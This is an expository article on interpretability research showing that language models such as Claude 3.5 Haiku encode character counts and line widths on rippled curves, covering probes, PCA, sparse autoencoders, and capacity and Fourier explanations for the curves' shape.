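# Curved Representations of Character Count, Position and Line Length in Language Models

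## The line-breaking task and the parts of the model that matter

In fixed-width text, no line exceeds a set number of characters. Source code, email archives, chat logs, scanned articles and court rulings often have this form, and a language model learning to predict them has to predict newlines as well as words. The line-breaking task is to decide, after each word, whether the next one fits on the line. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used this task to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024, handles quantities that appear nowhere in its input.

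Their main example is a passage about engineers choosing a chemical element, with an implicit limit of 50 characters per line. Its last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. The obvious next word is "aluminum", but adding it and the space before it would bring the line to 51 characters. The correct continuation is therefore a newline, to which Haiku gives a probability of 0.79. Gurnee and colleagues pair this prompt with one in which the atomic number is 50. The obvious next word is then "tin", which is the correct continuation because it would bring the line to only 46 characters. Both lines are 42 characters long at this point, so a model that had only learned to break lines at about that length would get one of the two wrong.

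To get both right, a model needs four quantities. The character count $i$ is the number of characters since the last newline, including those of the current token. The line width $k$ is the number of characters at which the text wraps. The number of characters remaining is $k - i$, and $\ell$ is the length of the next word, including its leading space. The model should break the line when $\ell > k - i$. With 8 characters remaining, it should break before "aluminum", where $\ell = 9$, but not before "tin", where $\ell = 4$.

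The arithmetic is simple, but the model has to guess two of its inputs, the next word and the line width. At "called", the next word has not been written yet, so the model must predict it before it can account for its length. It must infer the width from earlier lines, each of which gives a lower bound, because its last word fit, and an upper bound, because the word after it did not. The first line of the aluminum passage is 49 characters long, and the following word, "the", would have taken it to 53, so the limit is between 49 and 52. If it is 51 or 52, "aluminum" would have fit, so even a perfect reasoner could not be sure of the newline here. Gurnee and colleagues studied how Haiku uses the lengths of earlier lines, approximately, to place the next break. They did not try to establish how close it comes to the best possible inference from such bounds.

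### Tokens, the residual stream and attention

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a newline. Each token is represented by its integer index in a fixed vocabulary, which is unrelated to the number of letters in the token. Tokenizers usually attach the space before a word to the word itself, so "aluminum" counts as nine characters instead of eight.

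The model turns each integer into a vector, the token's embedding. Each token position then has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and at any depth it is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, which leaves room for different layers to store different information in different subspaces. Its individual coordinates have no special status, because rotating the whole space, and rotating the weights that read from it and write to it to match, would not change the model's behavior. Researchers who want to know what the stream holds therefore look for directions and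 subspaces in it. The values it takes on a given text are the model's activations.

Two kinds of layer write to the stream. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each moving information from one position to another. Any information in the vector at "called" about the rest of its line or the lines before it must have come through attention.

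Write $x_t$ for the vector at the position where a head writes and $x_s$ for the vector at some position it could read from. Up to a constant, the head gives that pair the score

$$x_t^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_s ,$$

and a function known as the softmax converts the scores for all available positions into weights $A_{ts}$ that add up to one. The head then adds to the stream at $t$ the weighted sum

$$\sum_s A_{ts}\, W_O W_V\, x_s .$$

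The product $W_Q^\top W_K$ is the head's QK ("query" and "key") circuit, which determines which positions the head attends to. The product $W_O W_V$ is its OV ("output" and "value") circuit, which determines what the head copies from those positions and in what direction it writes the copy. If a head at "called" gives the last newline a high score, the QK circuit produces that score, and the OV circuit determines what is copied from the newline to "called". Elhage and colleagues stress that one can study the two circuits separately. Once the attention weights are fixed, a head's output is a linear function of the vectors it reads, so a single head can only stretch, rotate, project and mix what is already in the stream.

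### Reading a quantity out of activations

The simplest way to test whether the stream contains a quantity is to train a probe, a small supervised model that predicts the quantity from activations. A linear probe fits a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot x + b$ is as close as possible to the true value, such as the character count, over many tokens. A logistic probe treats each value as a separate category. For counts from 1 to 150, it has 150 weight vectors and converts their scores into probabilities. Its training doesn't include the order of the counts, so if neighboring counts have similar weight vectors, the similarity comes from the activations.

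A good probe shows that the information is there in a readable form, but not that the model uses it, so *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) classes probing as a correlational method. Probing also requires the researcher to name the right quantity in advance. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to use only probes and patching, which replaces activations from one run with those from another, and made little progress. They had trained probes for a blend of token position and line width, which Haiku does not represent cleanly, and they had not expected to find the line width only at newline tokens.

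Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that holds most of the remaining variation, and so on. If a few of these components account for nearly all the variance, the vectors lie close to a subspace of a few dimensions and can be plotted. In the work on line-breaking, the vectors are often mean activations, one for each character count. Averaging removes most of the variation that comes from the words themselves. Keeping only the components that make a clean picture carries some risk. Chris Olah suspected in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the later components, which look like noise, may be what makes the distances between points correct.

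As for what such a plot ought to look like, the linear representation hypothesis gives a definite prediction. In the form that Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, set out, it makes two claims: every representation in a language model lies along a one-dimensional line, and the model's state is a sparse sum of such representations,

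$$x = \sum_j f_j v_j .$$

Here $v_j$ is the direction for concept $j$, and $f_j$ is how strongly the concept is present, which is zero for nearly all concepts on any given token. There can be far more concepts than dimensions because the directions need only be close to perpendicular. This is called superposition. If character count were a concept with one direction, the vectors for counts of 1, 2, 3 and so on would lie along that direction, with larger counts further out.

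Engels and colleagues dispute the claim that features are one-dimensional, and Gurnee and colleagues found that Haiku represents character counts along a curve. These findings don't refute every sense of linearity. Olah conceded that an earlier definition from his group, "features correspond to directions", had conflated one-dimensionality with mathematical linearity, in which features combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. He thought mathematical linearity was much more important, and a feature with several dimensions can have it. He also pointed out that a single property chosen beforehand, as in probing, corresponds to a direction whether or not it belongs to a larger multidimensional object. An accurate linear probe for character count is therefore poor evidence that the counts lie on a line.

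Sparse autoencoders start from the same sum and try to recover its terms. An autoencoder of this kind has an encoder matrix $E$ and a decoder matrix $D$. It computes $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ex)$, where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and training adjusts both matrices to minimize

$$\lVert x - Df \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_0 .$$

The first term penalizes bad reconstruction. The second penalizes the number of nonzero entries in $f$, though in practice a smoother substitute is used. The vector $f$ has many more entries than $x$ has dimensions, but only a few are active at once. A dictionary feature consists of a column of $D$, which gives its direction, and the matching entry of $f$, which gives how active it is. No one specifies in advance what the features should represent, so the method can find quantities that nobody thought to probe for. However, each feature is still a single direction,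 so the dictionary can only represent a curve by splitting it across several features.

An ordinary sparse autoencoder covers one layer. Since information tends to persist in the residual stream, separate dictionaries for each layer list the same thing many times. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, give a hypothetical example in which a computation with three features shows up as thirteen. Their remedy, the crosscoder, reconstructs several layers with one shared set of features. In the "weakly causal" variant, each feature reads from a single layer and helps to reconstruct that layer and all later ones. This greatly simplifies diagrams of which feature influences which, but Lindsey and colleagues warn that the resulting causal description probably differs from what happens in the underlying model.

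### The experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku

Gurnee and colleagues took a varied corpus of prose, removed every newline, and inserted new ones at the last word boundary that kept each line within $k$ characters, for $k$ = 15, 20, 25, ..., 150. At a width of 40, the first line of the Gettysburg Address has only 34 characters, because adding "fathers" would bring it to 42, while the second line has all 40. One line is therefore weak evidence of the width, and Haiku's predictions improve as lines accumulate. By the third line, it predicts newlines in the right places with high probability at every width. The accuracy curves for this result come from 200 passages at widths from 20 to 140. Haiku would still make some errors even with an exact value for the width, because it can mispredict the next word.

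The researchers built the dictionary by training a weakly causal crosscoder with 10 million features on Haiku. To see which of those features mattered for the aluminum prompt, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how features excite or inhibit one another on one input. The graph closely follows the arithmetic. Features for the width of the previous line and for the position in the current line feed into features for the distance from the limit. These distance features and features for the planned next word together activate features that favor a newline.

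Working out what each feature represented took longer. The team found dozens that seemed vaguely related to newlines and wrapped text, and reading the passages that activated them did not make the differences clear. The differences became clear when the team averaged each feature's activation at each character count in the rewrapped prose, which showed the range of counts it responds to.

### Why study a task that ordinary code solves

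Line-breaking is useful for studying a model's internal representations because a few lines of code can label every token in a passage with the exact character count, line width and characters remaining, without human judgment. To probe for sarcasm, researchers would first have to decide which sentences are sarcastic, and if the probe failed, they could not tell whether the probe or the labels were at fault. Line-breaking mostly removes that doubt. Researchers can also wrap the same passage at 40 characters and again at 60, which changes the layout but not the words, so a difference in activations is unlikely to come from what the passage is about.

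Line-breaking has exact labels, as many artificial puzzles do, but models also learn it from ordinary text. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, used gradients to cluster a language model's next-token predictions by skill. Gurnee and colleagues point out that even the smallest Pythia model, with only 70 million parameters, had a cluster for predicting line breaks in wrapped text among its top 400. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, have since run the wrapped-text test on Pythia and four other families of models with public weights. Gurnee and colleagues argue that researchers should prefer tasks like this one, which a model does consistently well, because the mechanisms behind them are likely to be crisper.

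If the mechanism is clear because Haiku does the task so well, it may be clearer than most of what goes on in a language model. Most concepts also do not have a numerical value at every token. Even within line-breaking, Gurnee and colleagues did not examine how Haiku allows for uncertainty in its count, how it combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width, what it does when the width changes partway through a document, or what it does when the next word spans several tokens or when several candidates of different lengths are plausible.

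## What it means to represent a quantity on a curve

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) gives a definition that covers both a quantity represented along a single direction and one represented on a curve, as the character count is in Haiku. Let $\mathcal{Z}$ be the set of values that a quantity can take, and let $\phi$ be a function that maps each value $z$ to a vector $\phi(z)$ in the model's activation space. The function must map different values to different vectors, and it must be continuous, so that a small change in $z$ moves the vector only a little. The set of all the vectors $\phi(z)$ is the feature manifold. If the quantity is a single number, the manifold is a curve. For hue, it is a closed loop, because hues form a circle, and for a place on a map, it is a sheet.

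The intrinsic dimension of a manifold is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point on it. Its extrinsic dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains the whole manifold. Any curve has intrinsic dimension 1, but a straight line has extrinsic dimension 1, a circle 2 and a helix 3.

Character counts are whole numbers, so their manifold is a set of separate points, and a smooth curve can pass through any 150 points. To call them a curve is to claim that neighboring counts have neighboring vectors and that the positions between the points are also meaningful. Olah suggested a test of this kind in Anthropic's 2024 update. If a model represents "midnight on Tuesday" as lying between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence of one continuous feature rather than several features that happen to occur together.

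A model could instead store 150 counts by giving each one its own direction, at right angles to all the others. The vectors would then fill 150 dimensions, and the vector for 42 would be no closer to the one for 43 than to the one for 140. Gurnee and colleagues point out that this is wasteful, and also fragile, because an estimate off by one character would produce an unrelated vector.

A curve also differs from a flat subspace, where coordinates can vary separately. If a model stores latitude along one axis of a plane and longitude along another, places spread over the plane. A circle also takes up two dimensions, but it leaves most of its plane empty, and knowing one coordinate narrows the other to at most two values. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might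 be, or never active together, like features for two breeds of dog. A circle does not split in either way, so they count it as a single two-dimensional feature.

Features in a language model also vary in strength. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, build this into the sum from which the linear representation hypothesis starts. In slightly simplified notation, an activation is

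$$x = \sum_f \rho_f\, \phi_f(z_f),$$

where $\rho_f$ is how strongly feature $f$ is present, $z_f$ is its value, and $\phi_f(z_f)$ is a vector of length one. The direction of a feature, fixed in the one-dimensional version, can now move within a small subspace as the value changes. The sum is still linear in the broader sense that Olah preferred. Every point on the curve lies on a ray from the origin. Moving out along a ray makes the feature stronger, and a change of value has to be a change of angle.

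### Distance along the curve

Continuity preserves the order of the values along the curve but says nothing about their spacing. A curve could devote half its length to counts from 1 to 10 and still satisfy the definition. Modell and colleagues therefore add a hypothesis about distance. They assume that for nearby values, the cosine similarity of two vectors (the cosine of the angle between them) depends only on the squared distance $d(z,z')^2$ between the values, through some smooth function $g$ that falls as the distance grows from zero. For vectors of length one,

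$$\lVert \phi(z)-\phi(z')\rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,g\big(d(z,z')^2\big) \approx -2\,g'(0)\, d(z,z')^2 ,$$

so a short step in the quantity produces a step in activation space whose length is $\sqrt{-2g'(0)}$ times as large. Any route along the curve is a chain of short steps, and adding them up gives the theorem of the paper: length along the curve equals distance in the quantity, up to a constant factor. The hypothesis does not restrict the similarity of values that are far apart. In Haiku, that similarity turns negative and then rises again, a pattern known as ringing.

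Modell and colleagues tried this on the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small, after isolating the relevant activations with a sparse autoencoder. They linked each point to its nearest neighbors and measured distances through the resulting network. The years came out in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99 between year and position on the curve, but recent years lay further apart than early ones. When they replaced each year with $\log(2019 - \text{year})$, where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released, the correlation between distances through the network and differences in the new values reached 0.99.

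The logarithmic scale describes well how GPT-2 spaces the years, but it gives weaker support for the hypothesis because the researchers introduced it after the ordinary scale had failed. Someone free to choose the distance can make many curves fit. Calendar dates are a cleaner case. In the outputs of an OpenAI text-embedding model, ordinary distance around the year gave a correlation of 0.97, but only after the team had projected the vectors onto their first few principal components. The components they left out often showed clear structure too.

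The obvious distance between two character counts is the number of characters separating them. Haiku probably doesn't space counts evenly along the curve. Gurnee and colleagues found that features and probes respond to wider ranges at higher counts, as one would expect if higher counts were closer together on the curve.

### Why an accurate linear probe does not show a line

Gurnee and colleagues first checked whether a linear probe could predict the character count from the residual stream. After layer 1, the probe did so with an $R^2$ of 0.985, meaning that its predictions accounted for 98.5% of the variation in the true counts. Even with a fit this close, the representations of the counts may not lie along the probe's direction.

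A small helix shows why that doesn't follow. Take counts from 1 to 100 and give count $i$ the vector

$$x(i) = \Big(0.02\,i,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi i}{50},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi i}{50}\Big).$$

The curve rises steadily in its first coordinate while going around twice in the other two. A linear probe with weights $w = (50, 0, 0)$ and no constant gives exactly $i$ for every count, so its $R^2$ is 1. But the first coordinate has a variance of only 0.33, against 0.5 for each of the others, so the probe doesn't use three quarters of the variance. If we instead predict the whole vector from $i$, the best straight line accounts for about 31 percent of the variance, and the rest comes from the winding. The winding also holds information about the count. The vectors for 42 and 43 differ by 0.02 in the probe's direction but by 0.127 overall, so in a noisy model they are much easier to tell apart with all three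 coordinates than with the first alone.

The opposite mismatch occurs if we drop the first coordinate and slow the rotation so that the 100 counts go around the circle exactly once. Each count still has its own point, so no information about the count is lost, but the best linear probe has an $R^2$ of only 0.61. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes between whether information is present and whether it can be decoded linearly, and warns that a linear probe may fail even when the structure is there.

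What a linear probe can read depends on the shape of the curve, and Modell's 2026 paper makes the connection exact. Any curve with extrinsic dimension $d$ has the form

$$\phi(z) = u_1 f_1(z) + \dots + u_d f_d(z),$$

with fixed vectors $u_k$ and ordinary numerical functions $f_k$. Apart from a constant, a linear probe on $\phi(z)$ returns some weighted sum of those functions. From a straight line, it can only get $z$ itself, rescaled. From the helix above, it can get $z$, a sine, a cosine, or any mixture of them. An accurate probe for $z$ means that $z$ is among the available mixtures, and leaves open how many others there are.

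Modell found a real case in Llama 2-7b, an open-weight model from Meta, using the release dates of 29,503 songs, films and books. He searched for the functions of the date that a linear probe could best predict. The most predictable function was almost exactly the date itself, which agrees with earlier work that used a linear probe to argue that language models represent time linearly. But a linear probe could also predict several other functions, and together they trace a curve on which the decades are roughly separable.

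Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) showed in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a linear probe can succeed even on an untrained network. They passed pairs of numbers through a fixed random transformation and then into small neural networks, some trained to report the numbers and some left with random weights. Once an untrained network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered the numbers almost perfectly. They then ran the regression in reverse, predicting activations from the numbers. At a width of 1,024, all the networks had a forward $R^2$ of about 1, but the reverse $R^2$ was about 0.2 for the untrained network, 0.78 for trained networks, and 0.99 for networks trained with a strong penalty on large weights. In DINOv3, a vision model trained on images without labels, probes recovered the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes with a forward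 $R^2$ of 0.88, but the reverse $R^2$ was only 0.18.

However, Kutluozen and colleagues note that reverse $R^2$ is low both when a quantity is represented faithfully on a curve and when it shares its space with a lot of unrelated information. The residual stream at any token of wrapped text also carries a lot of information about the word, its grammar and the topic, so a low reverse $R^2$ there would be weak evidence about the shape of the count's representation. The average activations for each count are a better place to look for a curve.

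Another test is whether a single direction works over the whole range of a quantity. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) tested this for a language model's belief about the mean of a bell curve, using probes for nine values of the mean between 300 and 700. Each probe was accurate at its own value but worked less well the further the mean was from that value. *The Shape of Beliefs* takes this as a sign of curvature and of a limit on how well any single direction can describe the belief.

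### The shape of the count in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Gurnee and colleagues averaged Haiku's residual stream after layer 2 over all tokens with the same character count in their rewrapped prose, which gave one mean vector for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components captured 95 percent of the variance among these means, so the extrinsic dimension of the curve is about six. Means on a straight line would have needed only one component, and means of equal length at right angles to one another would have needed 142. In the first three components, the means follow a winding path that looks like a helix. In the next three, the path is more complicated.

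The 150 logistic probes give similar results. Six components hold 82 percent of the variance of their weight vectors. The probes, trained on activations after layer 1, predict the count with a root mean squared error of 5 characters. A linear probe with an $R^2$ of 0.985 would also have a typical error of about 5 characters if counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150. Assuming a line is therefore about as accurate as treating every count as a separate category, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer the line.

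An error of 5 characters in Haiku's estimates may make the plotted curve bend less sharply than the curve those estimates follow. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations of tokens with the same true count, but the model's estimate for a given token may be several characters too high or too low. Each average therefore mixes activations from a stretch of the curve, which rounds off its bends.

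### Four ways to read the estimate

Gurnee and colleagues describe the count in four ways and treat them as views of the same object. Each view defines the model's estimate differently for a given residual stream vector $x$.

| View | The model's estimate of the count | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Features | The activations $f_1(x), \dots, f_{10}(x)$ of ten dictionary features | Finding one's way at the start |
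| Subspace | The projection $\pi(x)$ of $x$ onto the six-dimensional subspace | Interventions on the model |
| Curve | The point on the curve nearest to $\pi(x)$, with the length of $\pi(x)$ as a measure of confidence | Seeing how the model builds and compares counts |
| Probes | The probabilities $\mathrm{softmax}(Px)$ over counts from 1 to 150, where $P$ holds the 150 probe vectors | Analyzing the weights of attention heads |

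For a token whose activation lies close to the curve, the four should agree. At "called" in the aluminum passage, the nearest point on the curve should be near 42, and the probes should put most of their probability on counts around 42.

The subspace, probe and curve views can differ when the activation is far from the curve. Suppose that $\pi(x)$ lies halfway between the vectors for 30 and 90. The subspace view records its position. The probes can give some probability to both counts, but the curve view picks out only the nearest point, which on a winding curve might be neither 30 nor 90. The halfway vector is also shorter than the two it lies between, assuming these have equal length and different directions. Because mixing incompatible estimates shortens the vector, length is a reasonable measure of confidence. This doesn't establish whether later layers of Haiku use the length in this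 way.

The curve is the most compact of the four, with one number for the count and one for confidence. Unlike with the dictionary features, however, someone has to think of measuring a quantity before they can find its curve.

### Earlier circles and helices

Researchers had found curves like this in language models before. GPT-2 marks each token's position in the prompt by adding a learned vector to the token's embedding, with one vector for each of 1,024 positions. In GPT-2 small, these vectors form a helix, and three dimensions account for about 90 percent of their variance. Yedidia (2023), in *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix*, plotted nine GPT-2 models and found a clear helix in eight. He had no explanation for the shape, and remarked that a human designer might have put the positions on a line, using only one of GPT-2 small's 768 coordinates. Gibson (2025) later found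 that the vectors have fairly constant length after the first 100 positions, and suggested that this helps the model handle layer normalization, which rescales activations before a layer uses them and would disturb any information stored in their length.

GPT-2's helix encodes token position, not character position. A comma and a ten-letter word can each be one token, but the comma adds one character to the count and the word adds ten, or eleven with a leading space. Token position in GPT-2 also runs through the whole prompt, whereas the character count restarts at each newline. Wrapping a passage at 60 characters instead of 40 therefore barely changes a word's token position but can change its character count a lot. Within a single line, the two are easier to confuse because longer stretches of text usually contain more tokens. A probe for character count can do fairly well there by using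 only the number of tokens since the newline. Engels and colleagues also note that GPT-2's position vectors are a separate set of parameters tied to tokenization, and so differ from concepts a model has to extract from text.

Engels and colleagues grouped similar dictionary features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in order around circles. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B showed that those models use the circles to work out which day or month comes a given number of steps after another. Modell and colleagues later plotted the Mistral circles with a third principal component and found that they bend up and down along it. The original plots don't show this bending because they view the circles from above.

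For whole numbers, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a formula much like the small helix above. They modeled the activation for a number $a$ as

$$h_a = C\,\Big[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_4}\Big]^\top$$

with periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and fitted the matrix $C$ by linear regression. The intrinsic dimension is still one, but the curve can bend through up to nine dimensions. To test the fit in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, they replaced the real activation for $a$ with the fitted one in problems of the form $a + b$, and measured how much this raised the score of the right answer. The real activation raised it by 8.34, the helix by 7.21, and a PCA reconstruction with as many components by 6.13. When they fitted the helix to the numbers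 in scrambled order, it had no such effect, so the order of the numbers along the curve matters. On some other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5 and dividing by 5, PCA did better than the helix, which suggests that GPT-J's representation of numbers has further structure that the formula leaves out.

Weekdays, months and small numbers all appear in the text as tokens, so a model can learn a point on the curve for each one and mostly look it up. GPT-2 also receives each token's position as an input. But no token gives the character count, so Haiku has to compute it from the lengths of the tokens since the last newline.

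## Why the curve ripples

The model represents character counts on a curve that winds through six dimensions, though nothing in wrapped text requires this shape. Gurnee and colleagues explain the winding as a compromise. The model needs enough dimensions to tell neighboring counts apart, but using too many would take up space that it needs for other information.

### The capacity argument

Write $v_i$ for the vector that represents a count of $i$ characters. Whether the next word fits on the line can depend on a single character, so $v_{41}$ and $v_{42}$ have to differ by more than the noise in the activations. The same is true of every other neighboring pair up to a count of 150.

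If the counts lay on a straight ray from the origin, with a gap of $\delta$ between neighbors, the vector for 150 would be 150 times as long as the vector for 1. A gap large enough to tell neighbors apart would therefore make the longest vectors enormous. Layer normalization also removes differences in length, so all the counts on the ray would become identical. Counts on a line that misses the origin would stay distinct after normalization, but even an infinitely long line spans only 180 degrees as seen from the origin, which leaves about 1.2 degrees between neighbors on average.

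At the other extreme, 150 perpendicular vectors of length one are all 1.41 apart, but they take up 150 dimensions.

A curve that bends through a few dimensions falls between these extremes. The table compares four ways of placing 150 counts when no vector may be longer than 1.

| Arrangement | Dimensions | Distance between neighboring counts |
|---|---|---|
| Ray from the origin | 1 | 0.007 |
| Circle | 2 | 0.042 |
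| Three circles combined | 6 | 0.090 |
| Perpendicular vectors | 150 | 1.414 |

In the third arrangement, each vector combines positions on three circles of equal size. The counts go around the first circle once, the second twice and the third three times. The additional turns lengthen the path from one count to the next without lengthening any vector. They also bend the curve more, which looks like a ripple in a three-dimensional plot.

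Haiku's resolution is coarser than the argument requires. The probes on its early layers have a typical error of 5 characters, so they cannot reliably tell 41 from 42. The argument still works at a coarser resolution, since counts ten apart are 0.86 apart in the six-dimensional arrangement and only 0.067 apart on the ray. But unless the required resolution is specified, the argument cannot explain why the curve has six dimensions and not four or ten. It does get some support from the count of characters remaining, which Gurnee and colleagues studied only for values below 40. Two principal components hold 92 percent of the variance there.

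### Points on a sphere

To find out what shape the compromise takes, Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points on the unit sphere in six-dimensional space. The points form a closed chain, with the last next to the first, so that there are no ends to complicate the result. Each point attracts its six nearest neighbors on either side and repels all the others. The researchers chose six to match the error of the probes. (In the force law they published, the attraction weakens with each step along the chain, reaches zero at the third neighbor and becomes a repulsion at the fourth, so the zone that pulls points together is narrower than six.)

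The points settle into a winding closed curve. Each point has a high inner product with its close neighbors, a negative one with points further along the curve, and a positive one again with points further still, a pattern called ringing. Narrowing the zone of attraction or adding dimensions makes the curve bend and ring more. On a sphere in three dimensions, the curve looks like the seam of a baseball, the same shape that Modell and colleagues had found for colors, dates and years. Olah had predicted similar ripples in image models, and Gorton later observed them in the curve detectors of one such model, Inception v1.

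The researchers built the simulation to make nearby points similar and distant points different. It therefore shows that these two requirements produce ringing in a low-dimensional space, but it doesn't show whether training imposes them on Haiku.

### Ringing worked out by hand

A short calculation gives the same pattern. It assumes that $n$ counts are spaced evenly around a circle and that, in an ideal representation, each count would be similar to its near neighbors and perpendicular to the rest. The cosine similarities then form a matrix with entries $X_{ij} = f(i-j)$, where $f$ has a narrow peak at zero. This matrix is circulant, meaning that each row is the row above it shifted by one place, with the last entry moved to the front.

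Whatever the shape of $f$, the eigenvectors of a circulant matrix are waves that fit a whole number of times around the circle, and the discrete Fourier transform finds them. The eigenvalue of each wave is the matching Fourier coefficient of $f$, written $\hat f(m)$ for a wave that goes around $m$ times:

$$X_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=0}^{n-1} \hat f(m)\,\cos\frac{2\pi m(i-j)}{n}.$$

A model with only $k$ dimensions for the count cannot reproduce all of $X$. Keeping the $k$ components with the largest coefficients gives the smallest sum of squared errors. For a single smooth peak, these are the slowest waves.

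Take $k = 5$, and let the peak be so narrow that the slowest waves all have nearly the same coefficient. The five components are a constant, a sine and cosine that go around once, and a sine and cosine that go around twice. If $\theta$ is the angle between two counts on the original circle, their similarity is, up to a constant factor,

$$1 + 2\cos\theta + 2\cos 2\theta .$$

At 0° this is $1 + 2 + 2 = 5$, at 90° it is $1 + 0 - 2 = -1$, and at 180° it is $1 - 2 + 2 = 1$. Dividing by 5 gives cosine similarities of 1, −0.2 and 0.2. In the ideal representation, the last two would both be zero. In five dimensions, counts a quarter of the circle apart point in slightly opposed directions, and counts on opposite sides are slightly similar again. The similarity first reaches zero at 72° and is lowest, at −0.25, near 104°.

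A narrow peak needs fast waves to cancel the slow ones everywhere except near zero. Without the fast waves, the cancellation is incomplete and ringing appears. The same thing happens to a sharp pulse in an audio signal when a filter removes the high frequencies.

Gurnee and colleagues checked how well such waves describe the curve in Haiku. Fixed Fourier waves captured at most 10 percent less variance than the same number of principal components. Six principal components capture 95 percent of the variance, so six Fourier components should capture at least about 85 percent.

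The researchers note that the Fourier construction does not account for dilation, their name for the wider responses at higher counts. Ordinary sine waves have the same wavelength everywhere. If similarity depends instead on the difference between stretched values $g(i)$ and $g(j)$, where $g$ rises more slowly at high counts, then the natural components are waves in $g(i)$, which get longer as the count grows. The logarithm that Modell and colleagues applied to years stretches values in this way. Even without dilation, the fit would be imperfect because character counts have a beginning and an end, unlike points on a circle. Still, a linear map can slide the Fourier curve along itself, as it can Haiku's curve but generally not the simulated ones. Attention heads require this property to compare two counts.

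### Curves that come from word statistics

Rippled curves can also arise from how often words appear near one another, as Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues show in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026). Their theory is about word embeddings of the kind that word2vec produces, in which each word has a single vector and co-occurrence is the only source of information. If $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the frequencies of two words and $P_{ij}$ is how often they occur together, the inner product of their vectors is approximately

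$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j},$$

which is positive when the words appear together more often than chance would produce.

Karkada and colleagues assume that for words on a common scale, this quantity depends only on the distance between them. The years 1850 and 1860 should be related in the same way as 1950 and 1960. They call this translation symmetry. For the months, which form a cycle, it makes the matrix circulant, and the Fourier waves follow as before. Years have two ends, so the researchers solved that case separately. They assumed that similarity falls off as $\exp(-|\Delta x|/\sigma)$, where $\Delta x$ is the distance between two years and $\sigma$ sets how far similarity reaches. Each component is again a sine or cosine wave, with a frequency $k_n$ and an amplitude

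$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k_n^2}} .$$

Faster waves have smaller amplitudes, so a plot of the first two components shows a simple open loop. The ripples appear only in plots that include later components.

Embeddings that the team trained on English Wikipedia follow the predicted curves closely for the years 1700 to 2020, and so do activations in Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google. The embedding curves have small kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia has so many articles about those years that the symmetry fails there. The months still formed a circle after the researchers erased all information about how often months occur with one another. Other words also indicate the season. For example, "ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August".

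For years and months, this account is an alternative to the capacity argument. The derivation assumes that the embedding has as many dimensions as the statistics require, so the curve bends without any shortage of space. But with enough dimensions, the inner products equal $\exp(-|\Delta x|/\sigma)$, which falls steadily toward zero and never becomes negative, so the components ripple but there is no ringing. Ringing appears only if something removes the fast waves, as a shortage of dimensions would. The two accounts can therefore be combined, with the data determining how similarity depends on distance and the available dimensions determining how many waves the model keeps.

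But stripes away from the diagonal of a similarity matrix can have other causes. Karkada and colleagues trace the bright stripes in Gemma's matrix for years to the tokenizer, which splits numbers into digits. Years that share their last two digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, therefore have similar activations.

Karkada and colleagues' theory doesn't yet cover character counts, which are not words and do not co-occur with anything in the text. It would need a substitute for co-occurrence. A plausible one is that text 42 characters into a line continues much like text 43 characters in, so similar vectors can be used to predict what comes next in both cases.

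### What PCA does to ordered data

Much of the evidence for a winding curve comes from PCA, which produces waves from almost any ordered data in which neighbors are similar. Statisticians have long called the simplest example the horseshoe. In *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008) applied multidimensional scaling, a close relative of PCA, to the votes of 401 members of the US House of Representatives on 669 questions in 2005. The members of each party fell along a horseshoe.

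To explain it, they imagined members evenly spaced along a straight political scale, with a similarity that falls off exponentially with distance. If $u$ is a member's position between 0 and 1, the first two components are approximately

$$\sin\big(3.67(u-\tfrac12)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(6.39(u-\tfrac12)\big),$$

and plotting one against the other gives a horseshoe. Nothing about the members' politics is curved or periodic in this model. The wavelengths are about 1.7 and 1.0 times the full range of $u$, so stretching the range would stretch the waves by the same factor.

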